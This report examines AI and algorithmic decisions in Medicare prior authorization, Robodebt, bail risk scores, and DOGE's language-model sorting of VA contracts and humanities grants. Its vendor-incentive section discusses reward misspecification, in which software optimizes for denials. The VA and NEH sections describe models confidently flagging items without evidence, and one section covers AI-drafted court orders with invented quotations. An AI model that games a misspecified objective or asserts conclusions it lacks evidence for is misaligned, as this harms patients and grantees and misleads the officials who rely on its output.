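Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in October 2026, in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patient records, to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the services. They compared the two years before the launch with the six months after it, in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country.

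This design, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two groups of states rather than their levels. If injections fell by 10% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, the pilot's estimated effect would be a fall of about 15 percentage points. The design assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the pilot.

Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0%, or about 110 a month, relative to the trend elsewhere. The other services fell by 19.5%, or about 56 a month, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash and Barnett also found no significant change in the use of services that CMS had planned to include but never did, which makes it unlikely that something unrelated in the pilot states caused the fall.

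The pilot's effect on injections shrank from a drop of about 21% in the first quarter of the year to about 9% in the second. Its effect on other services shrank less, from 21% to 18%. The vendors may have fixed their worst problems, or doctors may have learned what to write in a request. The pilot may also have delayed some injections from winter to spring, which would make its lasting effect look smaller than it is. Barnett doubts that the extra work is worthwhile if mostly the same patients end up getting treatment.

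The study can't show whether the patients who went without treatment needed it. A fall of 15% could mean that doctors stopped giving useless injections, or that patients in pain gave up seeking treatment. Researchers could tell which only by finding out what happened to these patients afterwards. CMS has said it may track warning signs such as more surgery or new painkiller prescriptions. A rise in either among back-pain patients in the pilot states would suggest that many of the missing injections would have helped.

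The study also can't show what the AI added. In January 2026 the pilot states got prior authorisation, AI tools and a new way of paying reviewers together, while the other states got none of them. Prior authorisation alone might explain the whole fall in the pilot states, since spending in the earlier outpatient programme fell by 31% with the regular contractors handling requests, though over four years. Some doctors may not have submitted requests because they expected a refusal or didn't have time for the paperwork, which would have left the AI nothing to review. CMS could measure the AI's contribution by randomly assigning requests within a state to clinicians with or without AI, under the same coverage rules and the same pay.

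### What a wrongful denial is worth

Medicare reimburses its usual contractors for the cost of reviewing claims before payment, according to GAO. WISeR's vendors instead earn a percentage of the savings from requests that never led to a paid claim. EFF puts their share at up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. CMS estimates each saving by taking the average payment for that service in the region and deducting a percentage for claims the usual contractors would have refused anyway.

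Let *v* be the saving from one denial and *s* the vendor's share, so a denial that stands earns *sv*. Suppose that a wrongly denied patient's doctor challenges the decision with probability *a*, and that a challenge succeeds with probability *r*. The vendor then loses its payment in a share *ar* of wrongful denials, and on average each one earns

*sv*(1 − *ar*)

If a treatment costs $1,000 and the vendor's share is 20%, the vendor earns $200 from a denial that stands. If 10% of wrongly denied patients appeal and 80% of them win, the vendor still earns an average of $184 per wrongful denial. Resubmitting a request is easier than filing a formal appeal, and the vendor also loses its payment if it approves the request the second time. If 60% of doctors either resubmit or appeal, and 80% of them succeed, the average falls to $104. These percentages are illustrative, but the formula gives a positive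 result for any values of *a* and *r* below 100%.

This is the main weakness of taking back the payment after a successful challenge. The vendor loses what it gained from the denial but pays nothing more, so at worst it ends up where it would have been had it approved the request. To remove the expected gain, CMS could charge a penalty for every reversal. The penalty would have to be at least

*sv*(1 − *ar*) / *ar*

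which is about $217 in the example where 60% challenge the denial, and $2,300 where only 10% do. The fewer people who challenge wrongful denials, the larger the penalty must be.

Denials also cost the vendor money. It pays to process every resubmission, according to a Q&A sheet on the pilot posted by Warren County, New Jersey, and a clinician must review every denial, whereas software can approve a request for almost nothing. If each review costs $40 and 60% of denials need a second one, a denial costs the vendor an average of $64. Wrongly denying a $1,000 treatment would then earn the vendor $40 instead of $104. The vendor would lose $12 on a $500 treatment but earn about $2,000 on a $20,000 implant. It therefore has a strong incentive to wrongly deny expensive treatments but little incentive to do so for cheap ones.

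CMS also adjusts payments for quality, using audits of the vendors' decisions along with measures such as speed. But low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to EFF. Take a vendor that makes 1,000 correct denials at $200 each and no wrongful ones, so that it earns $200,000. If it also made wrongful denials at an average of $104 each, and CMS then imposed the full 10% reduction, its income would be

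0.9 × ($200,000 + $104 × number of wrongful denials)

Ignoring review costs, this exceeds $200,000 once there are 214 wrongful denials. After that, the reduction can't grow, and each additional wrongful denial brings in another $94. CMS also has stronger sanctions. It can withhold payments or terminate a vendor's contract, and a company expecting several more years of income would take that threat seriously. How well the threat works depends on whether the audits detect wrongful denials that nobody challenged.

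A vendor may choose the version of its software that brings in more revenue, and may invest in finding reasons to deny requests while spending little on finding its own mistakes. Medicare wants to reduce unnecessary care, but it pays the vendor for reducing care in general, and the software can end up optimized for that even if every employee wants to cut only unnecessary care. AI researchers call this reward misspecification, although here the faulty objective is in a contract. Clinicians who review the denials may not correct the problem, because their employer earns more when they agree with the software.

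The argument for paying vendors this way is reasonable. Doctors who earn a fee for each injection have a financial interest in giving more of them, and a reviewer on a flat fee has little reason to look hard for waste. Medicare also avoids paying for reviews that save nothing. But overtreatment by doctors and excessive denials by reviewers don't cancel out for individual patients, because one patient may get an unnecessary injection while another goes without a necessary one.

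So far there is no good evidence that the incentive has caused wrongful denials. Late answers and blank letters don't in themselves earn the vendors anything, and Innovaccer gave up possible income by approving everything. Those failures look like mistakes made in a rush. Virtix's denials could result from the incentive, but also from a strict reading of the rules or many incomplete requests. Independent clinicians could test this by re-examining denials of cheap and expensive treatments. If the incentive matters, wrongful denials should be more common for expensive treatments, especially where doctors rarely challenge denials.

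Two of CMS's ideas could strengthen the incentive. At the design stage, CMS was exploring an exemption for doctors who win approval for at least 90% of their requests. A vendor could then lose future income by approving too many of a doctor's requests, because that doctor would no longer need to request approval. In a June 2025 planning document, CMS also considered adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Some of these cost far more than a spinal injection, and many patients who need them can't safely wait for a second review.

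In May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice launching the pilot was a rule, not just guidance as the health department had argued, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before starting the pilot. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot, and a House committee's attempt to cut off its funding stalled.

### The same error in every case

Each vendor reviews all the requests in its state, so one fault in its software can affect every patient in the same position. Suppose the software misapplies a coverage rule, and 2,000 patients are denied treatment as a result. If 10% of them appeal and win, the other 1,800 still go without treatment, and the next patient with the same condition is denied too. Individual clinicians also make mistakes, but they don't usually all make the same one. To catch a repeated error, an agency has to look for patterns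 across cases, as CMS did when it questioned Virtix's denials.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did this kind of damage with a fixed rule and no AI. The government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job, claim benefits and correctly report no income. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so the system would calculate a debt. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches by hand, but under Robodebt the government sent many debt notices with little or no human checking. Recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with years-old payslips.

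Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so an annual average could not establish a debt. By the time the government conceded this in court in November 2019, it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. WISeR has safeguards that Robodebt lacked, most importantly a clinician who must review each denial. But in both programmes the person affected, or their doctor, has to prove the decision wrong, and people who are ill or short of money are often the least able to do so.

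## Bail decisions: judges against risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand a deposit of money (cash bail), or order detention. The defendant has not been convicted, so the decision depends largely on a prediction of whether they will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which is an estimate of these risks based on the records of earlier defendants with similar ages and criminal histories.

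Most bail risk scores are simple sums of points, much simpler than the language models some judges have used to draft court orders. The court delegates the analysis, and sometimes a recommendation, but the judge still decides. Unlike the clinicians at Medicare's vendors, bail judges don't work for an employer that profits from a particular decision, and they often overrule the scores.

### The missing outcomes

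A court learns how released defendants behave, but not how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judges' decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 80, including 10 people the judge jailed. Nobody knows how many of those 10 would have missed court. Researchers can't safely assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have had a good reason to jail them that the data don't include, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

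In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly got around this problem. They used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a machine-learning model on those who were released to predict who would fail to appear in court. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

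Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 in every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know the outcomes of all 90 defendants the lenient judge released, so they can let the algorithm choose 10 of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They don't have to guess what anyone the judges detained would have done. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 miss court, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to jail.

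In a simulation of a citywide policy, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% compared with judges' decisions, with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The simulation relies on guesses about what detained defendants would have done if released, based on released defendants with similar records, but the comparison between judges suggests that these guesses were not far off. Violent crime also fell in the simulation, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

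### Judges who overrule the score

Kleinberg's algorithm never advised a judge, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges had received risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges receive a report that grades the defendant's risk from 1 to 6, lists the factors behind the grade, and recommends release or detention. The report also includes facts that aren't used in the score, such as whether the defendant is homeless or whether a court officer considers the defendant a danger to a witness.

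The score recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and judges released 54% of those defendants. They also detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, for an overall override rate of 18%.

A judge might override the risk score only because she is more lenient than its designers, which reflects a difference in values rather than a prediction error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, the benchmark is releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

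Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved if released by comparing judges with different release rates. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 14%. Extending this trend suggests that 16% would commit misconduct if everyone were released. The estimate depends on the trend continuing, though other ways of extending it gave similar results. Without such an assumption, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly.

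On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than random when they overrode it. In the review formula for benefit claims, doing no better than random means that *d* is no larger than *f*, so review by such a judge could reduce errors only if the score were wrong more than half the time.

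The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. This fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that adding a person to an AI system helped mainly when the person was already better at the task. The high-performing judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the score about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

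The stronger judges also seem to have made better use of information that the score lacks. In a survey about setting cash bail, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive.

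A court could not easily act on these findings by letting only the good judges override. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, and override rates don't distinguish them either. Angelova and colleagues propose training judges instead, for example to consider whether a defendant can afford the bail they set.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A different score did much worse in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses age and criminal history to grade the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula then uses the grades to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", meaning release on a signed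 promise to return.

Random assignment deals with the selective labels problem in a neat way. Let *C* be the share of defendants from whom the judge demands cash bail, and *M* the share who get a signature bond and then misbehave. Let *T* be the share who would misbehave if everyone got a signature bond. The judge makes *M* errors of leniency. Of the *C* defendants who must pay cash, *T* − *M* would have misbehaved, so the remaining *C* − (*T* − *M*) are errors of severity. Adding the two gives

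errors = 2*M* + *C* − *T*

Nobody can observe *T*, but PSAs were randomly assigned to cases, so *T* is the same on average in both groups and cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's.

Giving judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not significantly change how many errors they made. They agreed with its recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when they could see them, but they demanded cash bail at nearly the same rate, in 25.6% of cases with the PSA and 25.2% without it.

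The PSA alone had significantly higher error rates than the judges for missed court dates and violent crime, whether or not the judges had seen its recommendation. The PSA never decided a case on its own, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its error rate. The range is narrow because the missing outcomes matter only where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, which happened in fewer than 10% of cases. A large language model tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse than the judges. All these results come from interim data.

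The formula may explain why the PSA did poorly. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judges' 25%. Adding 11 points to *C* reduces errors only if it lowers *M* by more than 5.5 points, so more than half of the additional defendants would have to be people who would otherwise misbehave. That is a high share, given that only about 16% of released defendants in Angelova's city missed court or were arrested again, and violent crime is rarer still. A score with a strict cut-off can therefore do worse than a judge on this measure even if it ranks defendants by risk more accurately.

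### Why the studies disagree

Scores have also had disappointing results in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score for people convicted of felonies in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency, although young people are more likely to reoffend and therefore get higher scores.

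| Study | Tool | Outcome counted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Machine-learning model, New York City | Mainly missed court dates | Simulated decisions, at matched jailing rates |
| Angelova and colleagues | Local points score, mid-Atlantic city | Missed court date or new arrest | Real overrides against the score, at each judge's release rate |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | PSA, Dane County | Missed court dates, new crime and violent crime, separately | Randomised use by judges; the PSA alone at its own cut-off |
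| Stevenson and Doleac | Sentencing score, Virginia | Reoffending | Real sentences after courts adopted the score |

The cut-off probably explains much of the disagreement. The studies by Kleinberg and Angelova test whether judges or risk scores are better for choosing which defendants to jail when the number jailed is fixed. The Dane County study tests whether a court would make fewer errors by following a particular recommendation, however strict it is. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a badly chosen cut-off counts against a good ranking only in the Dane County study.

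The algorithm's sophistication may matter less. Angelova's points score predicted misconduct among released defendants nearly as well as a machine-learning model of the kind Kleinberg used. But the city had built and tested that score on its own defendants, while the PSA is a general tool that many jurisdictions use, so the PSA may fit Dane County less well. Dane County's judges may also be better than most at bail decisions.

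Simulations also assume that judges follow the algorithm. In Dane County, the PSA changed few decisions, so even a much better score would probably have corrected few errors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

When judges do follow a score, they may have reasons other than its accuracy. Kentucky judges had long received a risk prediction for each defendant, and from June 2011 they also received a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants below a certain risk level. The economist Albright found that the recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges had less to fear from a mistake because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. If so, a recommendation can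 change judges' decisions without improving their predictions.

### Should judges defer to an accurate score?

Suppose a court has a score like the one in Angelova's city, which predicts misconduct better than most of its judges do. The argument that judges should simply follow it needs three further premises:

- Prediction is the whole task.
- The recorded outcome is the right thing to predict.
- The score is no less fair than the judges.

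In the city Angelova studied, bail decisions are almost entirely about prediction, because the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Even there, someone must decide how much risk justifies jail. In Kleinberg's simulation, a city could use the same predictions to reduce either crime or jailing, and the data can't show which it should prefer. Judges also set conditions of release. A high score for missing court doesn't show whether drug treatment would help the defendant turn up, and the better judges in Angelova's study made more use of treatment and counselling. Sentencing is clearly about more than prediction, because judges also have to consider what a defendant deserves, so the Virginia judges who were lenient with young people may have predicted their behaviour perfectly well.

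Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because police make more of them where they patrol more, so two people who behave identically can end up with different records. Those records affect both the risk score and the outcomes that researchers use to test it. "Failure to appear" also covers everyone from a fugitive to a parent who couldn't find childcare. Angelova and colleagues partly answer these objections. They got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted misconduct by its cost to society. So the judges were probably not just aiming at a different recorded outcome. But every version relied on arrest and court records of misconduct, which don't measure the harms of detention, such as losing a job.

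Fairness is harder to assess because two reasonable definitions of it conflict. A score is calibrated if the same label means the same risk in every group. It has equal error rates if people who would stay out of trouble are labelled high risk at the same rate in every group, and people who would get into trouble are labelled low risk at the same rate in every group. For example, if police later arrest 60% of the people labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk in each of two groups of 100 released defendants, the score is calibrated.

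| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk and rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Labelled low risk and rearrested | 10 | 16 |
| Not rearrested | 60 | 72 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were labelled high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

People in Group A who are not rearrested are three times as likely to be labelled high risk as those in Group B. The opposite error, labelling people low risk who are then rearrested, is more common in Group B (16 of 28, or 57%) than in Group A (10 of 40, or 25%). The error rates differ because 40% of Group A and 28% of Group B are rearrested, not because of a mistake in the calculation. The court could bring the error rates closer by using a different cut-off for each group, but then "high risk" would mean a different likelihood of rearrest in each.

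The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this conflict is general. Let *p* be a group's rearrest rate, *v* the share of its high-risk labels that prove correct, and *m* the share of its future arrestees whom the score misses. Then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If high-risk labels are correct equally often in two groups of defendants, but the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome (such as rearrest) occurs, the score can't have both the same false positive rate and the same miss rate in each group. The only exceptions are when every high-risk label is correct or the score misses everyone who has that outcome.

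COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, became the best-known example. The philosopher Susienka notes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that it produced more false positives for Black defendants and more false negatives for white ones. Its owner, Equivant, rejects many of the criticisms, and much of the dispute depends on how fairness is defined. In a study described in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, COMPAS was right 65% of the time, only slightly more often than online volunteers, who averaged 62% after reading short descriptions of the defendants.

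Still, the premise requires only that the score be as fair as the judges, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Kleinberg's algorithm could reduce jailing and racial disparities at the same time, while the weaker judges in Angelova's study reported giving weight to race. A score can therefore be fairer than many judges. But a court would have to decide which definition of fairness matters more to it, then check whether its own score is at least as fair as its judges by that definition.

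### Is a defendant owed a human decision?

Susienka argues that something is lost when AI makes such decisions, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. She thinks defendants are owed "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to people simply as moral agents. This requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means understanding what it will do to the defendant's life and endorsing it as their own. In her view, an AI system can't do this because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability, and a judge who merely reports its output doesn't do it either. She also worries that people who stop making these judgements will stop asking whether the law itself is just.

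She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer it. She thinks public debate should set the limits of a right to a human decision. She doubts that letting a human override the AI would be enough, because people in that role face strong pressure to agree with it. Bail judges are a partial exception, since they often disagree with the risk scores, though this doesn't usually improve their decisions.

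One reply is that many defendants don't currently get the kind of decision Susienka describes. In the city Angelova studied, judges usually decide from the written report before the hearing. The defendant then appears by video from jail, generally for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks no questions. The economist Mullainathan describes a system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge varies from day to day. A decision that depends on which judge is working that day shows little regard for the individual.

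Susienka could fairly answer that courts should hold better hearings, but her argument is about cases where the AI and the human are equally accurate. Where the judge is less accurate, relying on the judge harms someone, perhaps the victim of a crime or a defendant who is jailed but would have come back to court. Some defendants would surely rather go home on the advice of a score than have a judge take them seriously and then jail them by mistake. People therefore have a much stronger claim to a human decision when they are about to lose their liberty than when they are about to get it back.

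A court could automatically release the defendants whom the score recommends releasing, and give everyone else a proper hearing before a judge. In the city Angelova studied, judges would hear only about 16% of cases, so hearings that now last less than five minutes could last up to half an hour. The court would also release more people than it does now, because judges detain 12% of those whom the score would release. Some of these additional people would miss court or be arrested again. The longer hearings would improve decisions only if judges spent the time on matters such as defendants' mental health and money, which the best judges already consider.

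## US federal contracts, grants and regulations: language models given judgement calls

Bail scores predict events that courts record, such as missed hearings. In 2025 US officials began using general-purpose language models for decisions that are much harder to check afterwards, including which contracts a hospital system could do without and which humanities grants to end. The Department of Transportation then planned to use a language model to draft its regulations.

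### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and pays contractors for work ranging from nursing home care to landscaping. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, recruited Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, to work at the VA. He started on 17 March, and by the next day he had a first version of an AI tool for sorting contracts. The tool marked contracts as expendable with the label "MUNCHABLE".

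The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts. Lavingia told its reporters that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in the time allowed. At an hour each, the review would have taken about 560 people a month of full-time work, which would have been expensive but possible in a department of nearly 500,000.

Lavingia also published the code, and Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces much of the prompt. The process had four steps:

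1. The script cut each contract document to its first 10,000 characters, which is a few pages.
2. A language model extracted the vendor, a description, the total value and other details, writing "Not found" for anything missing.
3. The model received the same 10,000 characters again, with a list of criteria, and judged whether the contract was munchable.
4. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees.

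Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

The prompt ranked contracts by their distance from the patient. It treated bedside nurses (level 0) and "necessary consultants" (level 1) as safe, and anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" as munchable. Any service that employees could easily take over was also munchable. These last two rules decided most classifications, and the prompt left most of their terms undefined.

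| Instruction | What the model lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut services far removed from patient care | How hospitals depend on support services | It flagged internet service for VA offices |
| Cut work that employees could easily do | Which staff were available, and what they would cost | It flagged more than 500 contracts on this ground |
| Keep audits and compliance reviews, but cut "soft services" | Which rule wins when a contract fits both | It flagged many audit and compliance contracts |
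| Cut diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) work | A definition of DEI, and the pages likely to mention it | It flagged very few |

Some instructions conflicted. The prompt listed "healthcare technology management" among the services to cut, but that is a common name for the hospital department that maintains critical medical equipment, which the prompt listed among the services to keep.

The model also flagged contracts it had no information about. In one case it wrote "not found" in every field, then wrote that the contract met the criteria for cutting because there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The criteria allowed "N/A" only for contract modifications, so the model had no instruction to set aside a contract when it had too little information.

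The model often got contract values badly wrong. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica attributes some of these errors to outdated versions of contracts and others to the model extracting an irrelevant number from the text. The correct values were available in public databases, so there was no need to use a language model to find them. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

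The prompt includes "clarifications based on past analysis errors", so someone checked earlier results. But all of them were instructions to flag more contracts. Lavingia thought they probably came from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the script wasn't aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have made the opposite correction after finding that the model had flagged something a hospital needed. This kind of feedback can make a tool recommend more cuts without making it better at choosing them.

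### What officials did with the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025, ProPublica had found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research and another to help measure and improve nursing care. It is unclear how many cancellations resulted from the AI's list. The VA had ordered its first mass cancellations on 24 and 25 February, three weeks before Lavingia arrived, according to a letter from two senators published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025).

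The VA says its employees made the decisions. Its press secretary told ProPublica that the decisions were based on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by career experts, senior leaders and contracting officials. He said the cancellations would not harm veterans' care and called the use of DOGE's review a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia agrees that nothing was cancelled without human review, and says he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output.

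Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) summarises the VA inspector general's September 2026 review of the wider contract-cutting effort. Of 2,210 contract actions, the VA had terminated 435, terminated and then reinstated 100, and left 1,675 in place. The inspector general found that contracting officials had generally followed federal purchasing rules. Consulting made up 86% of the terminated actions, which supports the VA's claim that staff protected medical services.

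Other findings make the human review look weaker. On 21 February 2025, before the AI tool existed, officials had to review 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours. Four days later, VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered terminations before some reviews were finished. ProPublica found an email from the same period that limited a defence of a contract to 255 characters. The VA later reversed nearly one in five of its terminations, though a reversal may reflect political pressure as well as a mistake.

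Staff also may not have reliably corrected the tool's dollar values. In May 2025 the VA told Congress that it had terminated contracts worth $120.9 billion. Its list included a contract valued at more than $21 billion that was actually worth about $74 million. A VA official blamed a faulty dashboard, and there is no evidence that the AI tool caused this error. But if the department missed an error that large, it could also have missed a $35,000 contract listed at $34 million.

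The VA now says the terminations saved more than $1 billion. The inspector general did not calculate savings in the review, but puts the full value of the terminated contracts at about $1.1 billion, before subtracting what the VA had already paid and what it owes in settlements.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and other cultural organisations. In April 2025 it terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Several scholarly associations sued, and the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* describes depositions and records that detail DOGE's role in choosing which grants to terminate.

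According to the court filings, DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all" to DEI. The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. The prompt did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a grant to replace a museum's heating and cooling system, on the grounds that better preservation would help the museum serve diverse audiences.

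On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled the mass termination of humanities grants unlawful. She found that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE officials had made the decisive choices without legal authority. Her order permanently bars the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

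The finding about authority contrasts with Lavingia's account of the VA in *DOGE Days*, which says that DOGE had no direct authority and that agency heads made the real decisions. In the NEH case, the court considered who had actually chosen the grants, not only the formal arrangement.

McMahon also rejected the idea that using AI excused the government. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes her calling ChatGPT "the Government’s chosen instrument" for the project. A more accurate model would not have solved the constitutional problem. If the government may not cancel grants because of the viewpoint they express, a model that identifies those grants more reliably would only lead to more unconstitutional cancellations.

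### Drafting regulations and court orders

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, when the process can take months or years. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it needed only a "good enough" rule, not a perfect or even a very good one. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time of the report.

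Speed is a reasonable aim, since delaying a safety rule can lead to deaths, and much of a regulation is standard text that a model can draft and a lawyer can check. But the presenter reportedly described much of the preamble as "word salad" that Gemini could produce. In the preamble, which is published with the rule, the agency explains why it chose that rule and how it answered objections from the public.

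Courts can strike down a rule if that explanation is inadequate. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the Department of Transportation for revoking a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without adequate explanation. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to its choice. A model can write a persuasive justification for a decision that officials made on other grounds or barely considered, and lawyers checking the draft for false citations would not notice.

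Judges have also issued AI-assisted text without proper checks. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders containing serious errors. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion with quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued a restraining order that named people who weren't parties to the case. Neals later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate told him that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

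Lawyers in those cases spotted the errors within weeks because they knew the record and had a reason to read closely. No opposing lawyer checks a decision to cancel a hospital's maintenance contract. The hospital may notice the cancellation only when the equipment breaks, and by then it may not know who made the decision or why.

### When a capable model is still the wrong choice

**The deciding facts are not in the documents.** Better models fix part of this problem, since a current model can read a whole contract and software can fetch its value from a public database. But no contract records whether a particular hospital has an employee who could take over the work, especially during a hiring freeze. An AI agent could write to the hospital and ask, but its judgement would depend on the quality of the reply, and a hospital limited to 255 characters can't explain much. People who must decide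 from the documents alone have the same problem, so replacing the model with a rushed official would not help.

**The criterion is a contested value.** People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much support a hospital should buy from outside, or whether a grant on the history of a minority counts as DEI. A better model can apply a stated definition more consistently and point out where it is vague, but it can't give an official the authority to choose the definition. Asking several models doesn't solve this, because their agreement may only reflect similar training. An agency can partly fix the problem by having an accountable official write and publish the definition before anyone sorts the files.

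**The VA gets no feedback on outcomes.** If it cancels a contract it needed, the harm may be a delay or a broken device months later, which nobody connects to the cancellation. If it keeps a wasteful contract, nobody may ever notice. The department therefore has no good estimate of the tool's error rate or of how many errors its reviewers catch (*e* and *d* in the review formula for benefit claims). A better model might make fewer errors, but the department couldn't confirm this.

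The VA has had similar trouble with the AI chat tools its clinicians use to draft medical notes. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the department couldn't identify which records staff had created with AI, so it couldn't check them for safety problems. The VA could get feedback on its contract decisions by asking the affected hospitals, three and six months after each cancellation, what had happened, and by having experts review a random sample of the contracts it kept.

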